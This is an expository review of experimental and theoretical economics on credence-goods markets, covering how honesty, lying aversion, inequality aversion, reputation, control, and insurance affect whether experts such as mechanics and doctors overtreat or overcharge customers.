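Lowering both prices would leave more for the customer but give inequality-averse experts a reason to overtreat. At (4, 8), a correctly treated customer with a small problem gets 6 points while the expert gets 2. The expert can close this gap without losing any points by overtreating the customer, which is probably why overtreatment was so common at these prices. Under verifiability, no pair of prices leads a spiteful expert to treat customers correctly.

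In the market without checks, hostile experts can't make outcomes worse than the standard theory predicts, because it already predicts the worst outcome for customers. They act the same way as selfish experts, so only kinder experts make a difference, and they make the market better than predicted. With verifiability and equal-markup prices, the theory predicts perfect treatment, which kind experts can't improve but hostile ones can make worse. Kerschbamer and colleagues use this to explain why the market without checks did better than expected and the market with verifiability did worse.

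The argument is convincing for prices of 6 and 10, but it doesn't explain why experts avoided cheaper equal-markup prices. At the rates of bad treatment in the experiment, customers would have averaged between 2.2 and 3 points at (4, 8), well above the 1.6 they got for staying out. Experts would have earned 2, also more than 1.6. Yet when experts in the market with verifiability chose their own prices, they posted (4, 8) only 17 times out of 704, compared with 265 times for (6, 8).

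Experts may have avoided (4, 8) because they could earn more with (6, 8). An expert who posted (6, 8) and gave everyone the cheap treatment earned 4 points per trade, as long as customers kept accepting. Many customers did accept, although it was a bad deal for them. Dulleck and colleagues report that 53% of the customers who needed the expensive treatment at these prices didn't get it, which works out to an average payoff of about 0.9 points per customer. So verifiability failed partly because customers accepted prices that rewarded undertreatment, a problem that requires only selfish experts and trusting customers.

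### Lying, guilt and promises

Altruism, spite and inequality aversion are preferences about who gets what, but people may also care about how they get it. *Overpricing and Fairness in Markets for Credence Services* (Vranceanu, Lamiraud and Bouhlel, 2026) summarises the results of economists' many experiments on lying, a literature that includes *Preferences for Truth-Telling* (Abeler, Nosenzo and Raymond, 2019). Many people resist lying even when it pays. Those who do lie tend not to tell the biggest lie available, even though they would earn more by doing so. And people often refuse to tell a lie that would benefit the person they are lying to. This last result is particularly hard to explain by concern for the other person's payoff, since someone who cared only about that would tell the lie.

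Guilt aversion, a dislike of disappointing other people's expectations, makes an expert's conduct depend on what she thinks the customer expects. Cheating him will trouble her more if she thinks he trusts her than if she thinks he expects to be cheated, whereas a pure aversion to lying would be equally strong in both cases. Honesty based on guilt could therefore weaken as a market gets a bad reputation, because experts would think their customers no longer expected much.

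A promise gives the customer a reason to expect more, so a guilt-averse expert should feel worse about treating that customer badly. Breaking the promise may also trouble an expert who cares about keeping her word, whatever the customer believed. Beck, Kerschbamer and colleagues (2013) studied both guilt and promises in *Shaping Beliefs in Experimental Markets for Expert Services*. Vranceanu and colleagues report that experts who promised fair treatment were less likely to deceive their customers. This result alone doesn't show why, partly because people who already meant to behave well may be more willing to promise it.

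### Experts who have to state a diagnosis

In the credence-goods games described so far, an expert can cheat without lying. Vranceanu and colleagues studied a market in which the expert has to state which treatment she will provide. She diagnoses the problem, tells the customer whether she will use the cheap or the expensive treatment, and names a price. If the customer refuses, both get nothing. If he accepts, he never learns which treatment he received, but the cheap treatment fails on a serious problem, and the expert then pays a large penalty. This is close to liability without verifiability, so the main temptation is to announce the expensive treatment for a small problem and then provide the cheap one.

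Their model gives each expert her own lying cost, *k*, and each customer a dislike of being worse off than the expert, η, which is below 0.5. A solved problem is worth *v* to the customer, and the most he will pay is

(1 − η)*v* + η × the treatment cost he expects the expert to bear.

The customer will pay more for the expensive treatment because a high cost makes a high price seem fairer. But he knows that some experts who claim to provide it are lying. If *q* is the chance that the expert really provides it, and it costs *c* more than the cheap treatment, the gap between the two prices is η*qc*. An expert whose customer has a small problem lies if this gap is larger than her lying cost.

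If more experts lie, *q* falls and customers will pay less extra for the expensive treatment. The gap then shrinks, so experts with higher lying costs stop lying. The model settles where the share of experts who lie equals the share whose lying cost is below the gap. In this model, high and low prices can coexist even though some of the high ones are fraudulent.

To test the model, Vranceanu and colleagues recruited 220 students at a French business school, half of them playing experts. They played 24 rounds, with new pairs each round. A solved problem was worth 100 points. The expensive treatment cost the expert 40 points and the cheap one cost nothing. A third of the problems were serious. Experts lost 50 points if they gave the cheap treatment for a serious problem, and they hardly ever did so.

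When experts diagnosed a small problem, they told the truth and provided the cheap treatment about 30% of the time. Just over 60% of the time, they announced the expensive treatment but provided the cheap one. About 6% of experts (roughly seven people) never lied when they had the chance. Around 75% lied at least half the time.

The average price was 43 points when experts honestly announced the cheap treatment and 64 when they lied. Customers accepted nearly 80% of offers whichever treatment the expert announced. Ten points were worth a euro, but the computer picked only one round for payment, so the extra 21 points were worth about 2 euros if that round was picked and less than 10 cents on average. Most of these students were therefore often willing to lie for an expected gain of less than 10 cents.

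Honest experts tended to charge prices that shared the gains evenly. Their median price for the cheap treatment, which cost them nothing to provide, was 50, which split the 100 points equally. Their average price for the expensive treatment, which cost them 40, was 70, which left each side with 30. An expert who lied and charged 64 appeared fair because she seemed to be offering the customer slightly more than half of the gains, but she actually kept 64 points and left him 36.

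This price gap is much larger than the model allows. With experts lying in about 68% of cases and no diagnostic errors, an expert who announced the expensive treatment had only a 42% chance of telling the truth. Since η is below 0.5, customers should have paid at most 8.5 points more for the expensive treatment. They paid about 20 points more, perhaps because they believed the experts too readily or because both sides saw an equal split as the normal price.

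An expert may also set a fair price out of caution. She may charge 50 because she cares about the customer or because she's afraid he will refuse to pay 80. In the experiment, higher prices did make customers more likely to refuse. Vranceanu and colleagues therefore assume no kindness in their model, which can still explain why the expert leaves the customer some of the gain.

Telling the truth is harder to explain without a dislike of lying. The expert chose the message and the price separately, so a kind expert could announce the expensive treatment and charge only 50. At any given price, customers were more likely to accept if she announced the expensive treatment, so lying about a small problem would have made a sale more likely without costing the customer anything. Concern for the customer's payoff therefore gave her no reason to tell the truth. The experts who told the truth about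 30% of the time must have had some other reason, although some of them may have been slow to see that lying was profitable. Lying became more common over the 24 rounds and levelled off in the second half.

A fixed lying cost doesn't fit the data perfectly either. An expert with a fixed lying cost who always faced the same price gap would lie about every small problem or about none. But about 18% of experts lied sometimes, though less than half the time. Some of this is probably experimentation. Some experts may also have been content to tell a certain number of lies and still think of themselves as fairly honest, which the model doesn't allow for.

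The model also predicts more lying when experts can mistake small problems for serious ones. Errors make customers more willing to believe that the expert will bear the high cost, which widens the price gap. Vranceanu and colleagues tested error rates of 0, 5 and 20%, but experts lied in 67 to 69% of cases at every rate. Schniter and colleagues also found that unreliable tests didn't make experts less honest.

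### Are kind people more truthful?

If concern for others and dislike of lying are separate motives, kindness should predict honesty poorly. After the main game, Vranceanu and colleagues gave all participants two short tasks. In one, they chose how much of a possible 10-euro prize to donate to UNICEF, and in the other, they chose how much a stranger would get, from 1 to 6 euros, while their own payment stayed at 2 euros. Neither choice predicted how often experts lied.

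This fits the idea of separate motives, but the evidence is weak. Only 110 participants were experts, and the estimates are too imprecise to rule out a moderate connection. The second task was particularly uninformative because the analysis compared everyone else with people who gave the stranger only 1 euro, and just six of the 220 participants did that. Being generous also cost nothing, so even a selfish person could choose 6 euros for the stranger.

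The honest share in this experiment may be low because of who took part. Vranceanu and colleagues mention Besancenot and Vranceanu's *Profession and Deception* (2020), in which business students told selfish lies more often than medical students. People who choose medicine may be more averse to lying, or their training may teach them to take it more seriously. Either way, 6% is probably a poor estimate of the honest share among doctors.

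### When an inflated bill counts as a lie

A mechanic who fits a gasket and writes "new cooler" on the invoice has made a false statement, but it is less clear that a participant in a credence-goods experiment does so when she charges 8 points for the cheap treatment. Kerschbamer and colleagues called the roles "player A" and "player B" in their instructions. The same team ran the students' market without checks, and if they used similar wording there, a student who overcharged may have felt that she was picking the better of two numbers. The rules allowed her to charge either price, and the customer knew this, so she may have thought of overcharging as a move in a game, like bluffing at cards.

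In that case, the 88% overcharging rate is weak evidence of how these students would behave if they had to write a false invoice. Some experts who treated every customer correctly and charged them all the high price may have had an aversion to lying that the game never triggered. They would make the same choices as altruists with α between 0.4 and 1.

The experiment by Vranceanu and colleagues gives this some support. Participants were called "Expert" and "Customer", and the experts had to announce a treatment. They lied about small problems in roughly 68% of cases, compared with the students' 88% overcharging rate. But the two games also had different prices, penalties and participants, so we can't attribute the 20-point difference to the announcement alone. The instructions also called the announcement "non-binding", which some participants may have taken as permission to lie.

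Even with an explicit message, it can be hard to say who lied. Vranceanu and colleagues count an expert as lying if she diagnoses a small problem and announces the expensive treatment, whichever treatment she then provides. But experts had read in their instructions that the message indicated the treatment they intended to use. In 3 to 8% of cases where they diagnosed a small problem, experts announced the expensive treatment and then provided it. They told the truth by the wording of the instructions, but they overtreated the customer and earned about 24 points, when honestly offering the cheap treatment would have earned them about 43.

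Vranceanu and colleagues suggest that these experts felt better about charging a high price if they did the extra work. Kindness can't explain the extra work, because the customer's problem was solved without it. Some of it was probably due to confusion, since it became rarer in later rounds. But six of the 110 experts did it for more than a quarter of their small problems. They may have been unwilling to charge for work they hadn't done but seen nothing wrong with doing unnecessary work.

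A direct test would run the market without checks twice, with the same prices and the same kind of participants. In one version, the expert would only choose what to charge. In the other, she would also have to send the customer a written statement of the treatment she gave. The statement wouldn't affect payoffs, and the customer couldn't check it, so an altruistic or inequality-averse expert would have no reason to charge differently. If experts overcharged less often in the second version, a dislike of lying would be the natural explanation.

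## Markets in which honest and selfish experts mix

Customers often know that some experts are honest without knowing which ones, as when a car owner believes most mechanics in town are honest but can't tell which ones aren't. In the game without checks, nobody trades if all experts are selfish, and every problem gets the right treatment if all are honest. With a mixture, the outcome depends on how many experts are honest and how easily selfish ones can pass for them.

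### The honest share that trade requires

Suppose a share λ of experts is honest, the rest are selfish, and both kinds post the same prices, p0 for the cheap treatment and p1 for the expensive one. Customers know λ but can't tell the two kinds apart. The threshold below was calculated for this report from the payoffs in Dulleck and colleagues' game and is not a published result.

An honest expert always solves the customer's problem, which is worth v to him. She charges p1 if he needs the expensive treatment, which has probability h, and p0 otherwise. A selfish expert always gives the cheap treatment and charges p1, so he gets v only with probability 1 − h. If he gets o by not trading, he accepts when

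λ[v − hp1 − (1 − h)p0] + (1 − λ)[(1 − h)v − p1] ≥ o.

Solving for λ gives the smallest honest share at which he trades:

λ* = [o − (1 − h)v + p1] / [hv + (1 − h)(p1 − p0)].

The top line is the amount by which a customer with a selfish expert falls short of what he would get by staying out. The bottom line is how much better off he is with an honest expert than with a selfish one. In the laboratory game, h is 0.5, v is 10 and o is 1.6, which gives these thresholds:

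| Posted prices | Honest share needed (λ*) | Honest expert's average profit | Selfish expert's profit |
|---|---|---|---|
| (4, 8) | 0.66 | 2 | 6 |
| (6, 8) | 0.77 | 3 | 6 |
| (6, 6) | 0.52 | 2 | 4 |
| (5.6, 5.6) | 0.44 | 1.6 | 3.6 |

Charging the same price for both treatments makes trade easiest, because a selfish expert then cannot overcharge. An honest expert needs an average price of at least 5.6 to do as well as she would by not trading. If fewer than 44% of experts are honest, no shared pair of prices can satisfy both the honest expert and the customer. Among Erlei's online experts, 70% cheated nobody, which would be enough for trade at prices of (4, 8) but not at (6, 8). The 27% of students who cheated nobody would be too few at any prices.

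The threshold is higher if the better experts treat everyone correctly but always charge the high price, as many of the students seem to have done. With a high price of 8, such experts would have to make up 92% of the market. At a single price of 6, the threshold stays at 52%.

These figures also assume that customers know the honest share and care only about their own payoff. Customers who overestimate the share will trade even when it is below the threshold and will be worse off for it, at least until they learn the true share.

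### Selfish experts profit most

At prices of 4 and 8, an honest expert makes 2 points per customer and a selfish one makes 6. If customers stayed away, each would get 1.6. The honest experts' presence therefore adds 0.4 points to an honest expert's earnings and 4.4 to a selfish one's. Half of the selfish expert's 4-point advantage comes from saving on treatment for customers with serious problems, and the other half from overcharging the rest.

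This difference affects who wants to become an expert. Someone who could earn 3 points in another job would enter the market if she were selfish but not if she were honest. Suppose there are 80 honest experts and 20 selfish ones, so that customers are willing to trade at (4, 8). If another 22 selfish experts enter, the honest share falls just below the threshold and customers stop coming. Each entrant has little effect alone and no reason to consider the damage they do together. Honest experts who notice their colleagues' earnings and start to imitate them also lower the honest share.

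Lower prices could bring customers back for a while, but not once the honest share is below 44%. After trade stops, everyone makes 1.6 points, so cheating no longer earns more than honesty, but there is also no financial pressure to restore the honest share.

The arithmetic shows the direction of the financial incentive, but it is unclear how many experts in a real market would respond to it. Honest experts at (4, 8) still earn more than they would by leaving, and they may get satisfaction from doing the job properly, which the payoffs leave out. People who care about patients may choose medicine even if less scrupulous doctors can earn more. Experts also rarely see how much their colleagues earn by cheating.

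Honest experts would benefit if they could prove their honesty by posting prices that selfish experts wouldn't copy. In the game without checks, this is nearly impossible. A selfish expert who copies a pair of prices makes p1 − 2, so the high price, p1, would have to be below 3.6 to deter her. An honest expert who charged 3.6 for both treatments would lose an average of 0.4 points per customer.

### When prices reveal the expert's type

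Liu's *Credence Goods Markets with Conscientious and Selfish Experts* (2006) describes a market in which prices sometimes reveal whether the expert is selfish. The market has one expert and one customer, whose problem is either minor or serious. The expert is liable for fixing any problem she agrees to treat, but the customer cannot verify which treatment she provides. She posts her prices, diagnoses the problem, and then either turns the customer away or offers to treat him at one of those prices. He can refuse the offer.

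A selfish expert cares only about profit. A conscientious one also gets satisfaction from solving the problem, in proportion to the harm it would have caused the customer. Liu assumes this satisfaction is large enough that a conscientious expert would repair a serious problem for free. But she still charges as much as she can without losing the customer. She is more like the students who treated everyone correctly and charged them the high price than like a fully honest expert.

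The following example uses original numbers, except that the two treatments still cost 2 and 6 points. A customer loses 4 points if a minor problem goes untreated and 10 if a serious one does. One problem in five is serious, so an untreated problem costs him 5.2 points on average. He would pay 5.2 in advance for a promise to fix whatever was wrong, but a selfish expert would break that promise. She would turn him away if his problem was serious, because treating it would cost her 0.8 points more than he paid.

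If the expert is certain to be selfish, she posts prices of 4 and 10, a result Liu takes from Fong (2005). The customer always accepts an offer at 4 but accepts an offer at 10 only a quarter of the time. If the expert tells the truth about a minor problem, she makes 2 points. If she claims it's serious, she has a one-in-four chance of making 8, which also averages 2. Because the customer often refuses the higher price, the expert gains nothing by lying and, in this equilibrium, tells the truth. These refusals also leave three quarters of serious problems untreated.

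Now suppose the expert may be conscientious. In one kind of equilibrium, the two types post different prices. The selfish expert keeps her prices of 4 and 10, while the conscientious one posts a single price of 4.25 and repairs everything. At 4.25, a selfish expert would treat only minor problems and make 1.8 points per customer on average, exactly what she makes at her own prices. The conscientious expert doesn't want to copy the selfish expert's high price, because the customer would probably refuse and his problem would go unsolved.

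In the other kind of equilibrium, both types post the same single price. The conscientious expert repairs everything, losing money on serious problems, while the selfish expert treats minor problems and turns serious ones away. A customer who is offered treatment doesn't know which type of expert he has, but he can infer that his problem is less likely to be serious. The more likely the expert is to be conscientious, the less the offer lowers the chance of a serious problem, and the more the customer will pay. He will pay up to 4.29 if 20% of experts are conscientious and up to 4.67 if half are. The selfish expert's profit rises with the price.

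Many prices are possible in both kinds of equilibrium, partly because Liu assumes that customers take an unexpectedly high price as a sign that the expert is selfish. To compare markets, Liu picks the equilibrium that is most profitable for the expert. In the example, conscientious and selfish experts then charge different prices when fewer than about 17% of experts are conscientious, and the same price when more are. The table shows the average value lost per customer to untreated problems.

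| Conscientious share | Prices | What happens to a serious problem if the expert is selfish | Average loss |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0% | Selfish expert's prices only | Customer accepts treatment a quarter of the time | 0.60 |
| 10% | Different | Customer accepts treatment a quarter of the time | 0.54 |
| 20% | Same | Expert turns him away | 0.64 |
| 25% | Same | Expert turns him away | 0.60 |
| 50% | Same | Expert turns him away | 0.40 |
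| 100% | Conscientious expert's price only | No selfish experts | 0 |

When between 17% and 25% of experts are conscientious, the market does worse than it would with none. Conscientious experts make customers willing to accept a single moderate price, and selfish experts use that price to pick out the profitable cases.

In this example, the loss is never more than about 10% above what it would be with selfish experts alone, and outside that narrow range conscientious experts reduce the loss. The problem disappears if the average repair is worth at least as much to the customer as the expensive treatment costs. Liu shows that both types then post a single price and repair everything. That condition holds easily in the laboratory game, where solving either problem is worth 10 points.

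The published version, *Credence Goods Markets With Conscientious And Selfish Experts* (2011), states the result more strongly, concluding that a conscientious expert's presence may lead the selfish one to commit more fraud. Balafoutas and Kerschbamer point out that this depends on an unusual definition of overcharging. In the example, a customer with a minor problem pays 4.29 for a repair worth only 4 to him, which Liu counts as overcharging. But the expert has posted only one price and charges it, so her bill contains no false claim. A conscientious expert would charge him the same. Customers with serious problems are harmed more, because the selfish expert no longer offers to treat them.

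Competition between experts removes the equilibrium with different prices, since customers would never visit someone whose prices identified her as selfish. The equilibrium with a single price can survive. In the example, competition pushes this price down to the average cost of treatment, 2.8 points, so conscientious experts just break even. Selfish experts, whom customers can't tell apart from conscientious ones, again earn more. They make 0.8 on each minor problem and turn away the serious ones, for an average of 0.64 per visitor. A selfish expert could try to attract more customers with a lower price, but that would reveal she is selfish. If more than four in nine experts are conscientious, customers prefer to pay 2.8 for a reasonable chance of having a serious problem fixed.

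### Who keeps the gains from trust

Balafoutas and Kerschbamer also discuss a model by Fong, Liu and Wright (2014) that reverses Liu's rules, with verifiability but no liability. Customers can again refuse treatment after hearing an expert's recommendation, and some experts always recommend truthfully, even when this lowers their profit. Their presence makes customers more willing to accept advice. A selfish expert can therefore charge more for the wrong treatment, and she gives bad advice in more circumstances than she would without honest experts in the market.

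Even when honesty improves treatment, customers may not benefit. Hu and Lei (2023), in *Credibility in Credence Goods Markets*, study an expert who chooses her own diagnostic test and reports the result. With some known probability she must report truthfully, for example because a third party may be monitoring her. Otherwise she can report anything. Customers see the treatment and choose whether to buy it.

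With the costs and losses from the previous example, an expert who can't be held to the truth can still do business by posting equal-markup prices of 4 and 8. She makes 2 points either way, so customers can believe her. A customer with a serious problem pays 8 to avoid a loss of 10, which leaves customers 0.4 points better off on average. If the expert is certain to be truthful, she doesn't need equal markups to be believed, so she can raise the high price to 10. She then makes 2.4 points on average, and her customers gain nothing.

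Hu and Lei prove a more general version of this. Once the expert's credibility is above a critical level, any further increase raises her profit, and customers never gain from her services. This assumes that she has no competitors and sets the prices, so she can charge customers for her greater honesty. If several experts were known to be truthful, they would have to compete for customers, who should then get some of the benefit.

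### Altruism that depends on income

Conscientious experts in Liu's model care about repairs regardless of how much they earn. Farukh, Kerkhof and Loebbing (2020), in *Inefficiency and Regulation in Credence Goods Markets with Altruistic Experts*, assume instead that experts care more when they are better off. Each expert serves many customers and chooses the quality, *a*, of her work. Customers can't observe quality above a basic minimum and can't make payment depend on the outcome.

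An expert with income y values an extra euro of her own as much as W′(y) euros for a customer. W′(y) is always above 1, so she puts herself first, but it falls as her income rises. If v(a) is what quality is worth to the customer and c(a) is what it costs her, she improves her work until

v′(a) = W′(y)c′(a).

The expert spends another euro on quality only if it brings the customer at least W′(y) euros of benefit. If W′(y) is 5, she won't do work that costs her one euro and is worth four to the customer. If a higher income lowered W′(y) to 2, she would.

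If an expert had only one patient, he would have a reason to pay more than the minimum, because his money would make her better off and so more attentive to him. But if she has a thousand patients, one patient's extra payment hardly changes her income, and the other patients share whatever improvement it buys. So each patient offers only enough to cover the cost of minimum service, and they all get minimum service. They could all do better by agreeing to pay more.

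A minimum price can solve this problem. Up to a certain level, raising it benefits both experts and customers, because customers value the improvement in quality more than the extra they pay. Beyond that, further increases help experts but hurt customers. A subsidy to customers doesn't help, because they offer less of their own money and the expert's income stays the same.

A minimum price can also backfire if new experts are free to enter. The higher price attracts them until the extra profit is gone. Experts then earn no more than before, so they are no kinder to customers, who pay more for the same minimum quality. Farukh and colleagues therefore argue for combining price regulation with limits on entry, as many countries do for doctors and lawyers.

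This inefficiency requires both altruism that grows with income and many customers per expert. If an expert gave her customers' welfare a constant weight, her income wouldn't affect the quality of her work, and raising the price would only move money to her. If she had just one customer, he would account for the whole effect of his payment. In Liu's model, adding conscientious experts could make the market worse than one with only selfish experts. Here, by contrast, the market fails to make use of altruism, but altruism does no harm, because purely selfish experts would provide minimum quality at any price.

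To support their assumption about income, Farukh and colleagues analysed German survey data on charitable donations. They used changes in the average income of each person's occupation to separate the effect of income from other differences between people. An extra 100 euros of net income made people 2.4 percentage points more likely to donate and raised donations by 13 euros. This is reasonable evidence that people become more generous as they get richer, but indirect evidence about how they work. A dentist who gives more to charity after a pay rise might still drill healthy teeth. Experts would also gain from higher regulated prices even if the theory were false, so they are not neutral judges of it.

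If experts treat customers worse when they earn less, competition can reduce honest conduct by lowering their earnings, even when no honest expert leaves the market.

### Reputation and imitation

All of these models involve a single transaction. Even a selfish expert may find it worthwhile to behave honestly if they expect to see the same customer again. Kreps and Wilson (1982), in *Reputation and Imperfect Information*, showed that slight uncertainty about what other players want can be enough to make a reputation worth building. A small share of honest experts could therefore improve the conduct of many selfish ones, as long as customers think any given expert might be honest.

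*A Theory of Credibility* (Sobel, 1985) applies this kind of reasoning to a person whose motives are uncertain. She can become credible only by repeatedly giving accurate information or doing useful work. At some point she may gain more by exploiting that credibility than by keeping it. A selfish adviser who values a client's continued trust at 10 points will tell the truth when a lie would gain her 5 and lie when it would gain her 20.

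An adviser's honest record on small matters may be weak evidence of what the adviser will do when the stakes are high. The record is evidence of honesty only if a selfish adviser would have been less likely to keep it. Suppose 30% of advisers are honest. If every selfish adviser imitates them perfectly while the stakes are low, then after ten pieces of good advice the chance that a particular adviser is honest is still 30%. If a selfish adviser would instead have cheated detectably 20% of the time, the same record raises that chance to 80%.

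Reputation also works only against fraud that the customer can notice. At prices of 4 and 8, a selfish expert can save 4 points by undertreating a regular customer, but his car will break down and he may never return. If she treats him correctly and charges 8 every time, she makes an average of 4 points per visit, compared with 1.6 without him. She loses 2.4 points per visit if he leaves, so undertreating him is a bad idea if she expects at least two more visits. She has much less reason to stop overcharging, because he can't tell whether any single bill is correct. He might become suspicious after a long run of high bills, since an honest expert would charge only one customer in 32 the higher price five times in a row.

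Wanting a good reputation can also make an honest adviser lie. In Morris's *Political Correctness* (2001), an adviser has the same goals as the person she advises, so she would normally tell him the truth. But he thinks she may be biased towards one decision. If the truth favours that decision, telling it makes her look biased, and he may ignore her in future.

Suppose half of mechanics are honest and the other half always recommend a new cooler, while half of cars need a cooler and the rest need a gasket. The customer never finds out whether a recommendation was right. If a mechanic recommends a cooler, the chance that she is honest falls from one half to one third. If she recommends a gasket, the customer can be certain she is honest. An honest mechanic who wants him to listen to her next time therefore has a reason to recommend a gasket even when the car needs a cooler.

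Morris shows that if the adviser cares enough about her reputation, her advice conveys no information. This can happen even if she isn't vain or greedy, since in the repeated version of the model she cares about her reputation only because she wants her good advice to influence later decisions.

The damage can also keep people from asking for advice. Hu and Lei describe a model by Ely and Välimäki (2003) in which bad experts always recommend the expensive treatment, and good experts are so anxious not to look like them that profitable trade can disappear. Stronger concern for reputation may therefore make selfish experts behave better but honest ones behave worse. Which effect matters more depends partly on whether customers later learn the truth, because an honest expert has less to fear if they will find out she was right.

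### Mechanisms that need only a little honesty

Most honest experts in these models give up money by being honest, which limits how many there can be. In *Nash Implementation with Partially Honest Individuals*, Dutta and Sen (2012) study how much a group can achieve with a much weaker kind of honesty. A partially honest person tells the truth unless lying would get her an outcome she prefers. Some experts in Kerschbamer and colleagues' experiment had a similar preference, and treated customers correctly only when it cost them nothing.

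Dutta and Sen consider an organiser who doesn't know the relevant facts and chooses an outcome using reports from a group of people who all do. If all but one agree, the organiser follows the majority's report. Suppose three mechanics have inspected a car and all say that it needs a new cooler when a gasket would do. None of them can change the outcome by changing her own report, so three selfish mechanics have no reason to abandon the lie. But the lie is unstable if one of them is partially honest, because she prefers to tell the truth when doing so leaves her no worse off.

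The other two could still outvote her. So when too few participants agree, the mechanism has everyone name a number and lets whoever names the highest choose the outcome. Either liar can therefore break up the majority to try to get an outcome she likes better. Dutta and Sen show that, with at least three participants, a single partially honest person is enough to achieve a wide range of goals, even if the organiser doesn't know who she is.

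The goals must satisfy a condition called "no veto power", which rules out much of what a car owner would want. If all participants but one have the same favourite outcome, the organiser must regard that outcome as acceptable. If two of the three mechanics most want to sell a new cooler, perhaps because they share the profit, the goal of always choosing the correct repair fails this condition, so the theorem gives the owner no protection against them. The theorem is more useful when the experts' interests conflict or when none of them profits from the repair.

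Dutta and Sen's mechanism also requires several people who know the facts, whereas a typical customer has one expert and can't judge that expert's diagnosis. Paying three mechanics to inspect every car might cost more than the fraud it prevents. Equal-markup prices rely on the same weak preference for honesty and need only one expert per customer, but nearly every expert must have that preference, while Dutta and Sen's mechanism needs just one person in the group who has it.

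## How checks, pay and competition change honest behaviour

Most models of mixed markets assume that an expert is either honest or selfish and stays that way. In experiments, people's honesty also depends on their circumstances. An expert who bills one customer correctly may cheat the next because that customer has shown that he distrusts her, because an insurer is paying, or because someone else can tell the lie for her.

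### Minimum standards and distrust

*The Hidden Costs of Control* (Falk and Kosfeld, 2006) tested whether controlling people makes them less willing to do more than they have to. A worker received 120 points and decided how many to give up for an employer, who got 2 points for each one. Before she decided, the employer could either impose a minimum of 5, 10 or 20 points, depending on the version of the experiment, or leave her free to choose. A selfish worker gives nothing when she is free and exactly the minimum when she isn't, so an incentive-only model predicts that the employer always does better by imposing the minimum.

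| Minimum the employer could impose | Average given when left free | Average given under the minimum |
|---|---|---|
| 5 | 25 | 12 |
| 10 | 23 | 18 |
| 20 | 17 | 25 |

The two lower minimums reduced the total that workers contributed, because generous workers cut back by more than selfish workers had to add. With a minimum of 20, selfish workers had to add enough to offset those cuts.

Most of the workers who reacted badly said they took the minimum as a sign of distrust. Guilt aversion could have the same effect. An employer who insists on 10 points seems to expect about 10, so a worker who gives him 10 doesn't feel she has let him down. Workers gave more when the experimenters set the minimum than when the employer chose to impose it, which suggests they minded his decision more than the limit itself.

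Later experiments found a weaker effect. Ziegelmeyer and colleagues (2012) repeated the experiment four times and largely confirmed that control has hidden costs, but these were usually too small to outweigh what the employer gained by imposing the minimum. FORRT's online atlas of replications lists only this replication of *The Hidden Costs of Control* and records its outcome as "mixed". Kessler and Leider (2012) found that a minimum often did no harm if both sides had agreed to it. The cost also disappears when the minimum binds both parties, perhaps because a shared rule doesn't single anyone out as untrustworthy.

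The evidence about honesty is indirect, because a worker in this game can be stingy but can't lie. The nearest equivalent in a credence-goods market is liability, which sets a minimum standard for treatment. A mechanic who resents that standard still has to fix the car, but she may become less honest about the bill.

### Customers who do their own checking

Customers can look up a fault online and tell the expert what they found. *Credence goods markets, online information and repair prices* (Kerschbamer, Neururer and Sutter, 2023) tested this with computer repairs in Germany. Researchers took computers with a fault they had created to repair shops. Some customers only asked for a repair, while others also mentioned a vague diagnosis from a website. The shops fixed 98% of the computers, so competence was hardly an issue, but customers who mentioned a diagnosis paid more on average. Perhaps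 a vague diagnosis shows the expert how little the customer knows, or which expensive explanation he is ready to believe.

Mentioning a second opinion doesn't seem to help much either. In a study of dentists by Gottschalk and colleagues (2020), an undercover patient said he had uploaded his X-ray to a website and was waiting for other dentists' advice. Overtreatment fell slightly, but not by a statistically significant amount. Bindra and colleagues (2021) had customers tell computer repair shops that they had already been to another expert, which neither lowered the price nor led to more successful repairs. As Kerschbamer, Neururer and Sutter point out, a customer on his second visit will probably accept what he is offered, because a third visit would take more time and money.

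A laboratory study by Mimra and colleagues (2016) found less overtreatment in a market that allowed second opinions than in one that didn't. But real customers can always get a second opinion, so experts may already take this into account before a customer mentions it.

Online ratings worked better in the German experiment, especially on platforms that filter out untrustworthy reviews. Highly rated shops tended to do appropriate work at reasonable prices, even though reviewers could judge little beyond friendliness and speed. Such ratings help customers find better experts but don't necessarily make any expert behave better. In a study of car mechanics, Schneider found hardly any sign that the prospect of repeat business improved their behaviour.

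### When an insurer pays

In an earlier field experiment, the same three researchers changed only who seemed to be paying. The University of Cologne describes it in *Insurance causes costs of services to rise* (2016). They took identical computers, each with one destroyed memory module, to 61 Austrian repair shops. The repair normally takes no more than half an hour. All customers asked for a receipt, but some said they needed it because their insurance would cover the cost.

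The average bill was €70.17 without insurance and €128.68 with it, an increase of 83%. In five cases, shops did needless repairs for insured customers, and these bills averaged €200.58. If half of the 58 successful repairs were for insured customers, the other 24 insured bills would still have averaged about €114, so needless repairs explain only part of the increase.

Most of the rest came from billed working time. On the 27 invoices that listed hours, uninsured customers paid for 33 minutes on average and insured customers for 61. The researchers attribute about €41, or 70%, of the total difference to these extra 28 minutes. Nothing about the computers required the extra time, though some shops may really have worked more slowly when an insurer was paying.

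The shops billed uninsured customers for almost exactly the time the job should have taken, but the insured bills show that at least some of this honesty depended on whether the customer was insured. An auditor who looked only at the uninsured invoices might have missed this.

An expert who cares about her customer has less reason not to overcharge when the customer is insured, because an inflated bill no longer costs him anything. Even an altruist will then overcharge unless she also cares about the insurer. By contrast, an expert who dislikes lying should be equally reluctant to overcharge whoever pays, because the invoice is just as false.

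But selfish experts would also raise their bills if they expected fewer complaints. When the researchers asked 15 repair shops to choose among five explanations, most chose the one that insured customers worry less about costs because a third party pays. That could lead to higher bills without any change in the experts' consciences. The experiment shows that insurance makes bills less honest, but it can't show how much of the change came from experts feeling less sympathy and how much from customers resisting less.

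### Insurance when the diagnosis is uncertain

Insurance had a much smaller effect in a laboratory experiment where experts couldn't bill for treatment they hadn't provided (verifiability). Balafoutas, Fornwagner and colleagues (2023), in *Diagnostic uncertainty and insurance coverage in credence goods markets*, had 576 students play 24 periods of a market game. Customers had a serious problem 40% of the time and gained 150 points when their problem was solved. The cheap treatment cost the expert 20 points and the expensive one 60. Experts who undertreated a customer had to pay 50 points in compensation. Insured customers paid a premium of 80 points and nothing for the treatment.

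The experts paid for a test before choosing a treatment. The test was always right in one version and right 70% of the time in another. Following the test was the efficient choice in both versions, and experts did so 76.8% of the time when it was always right and 70.4% of the time when it wasn't. Across both versions, they followed it 75.9% of the time for uninsured customers and 71.5% of the time for insured ones.

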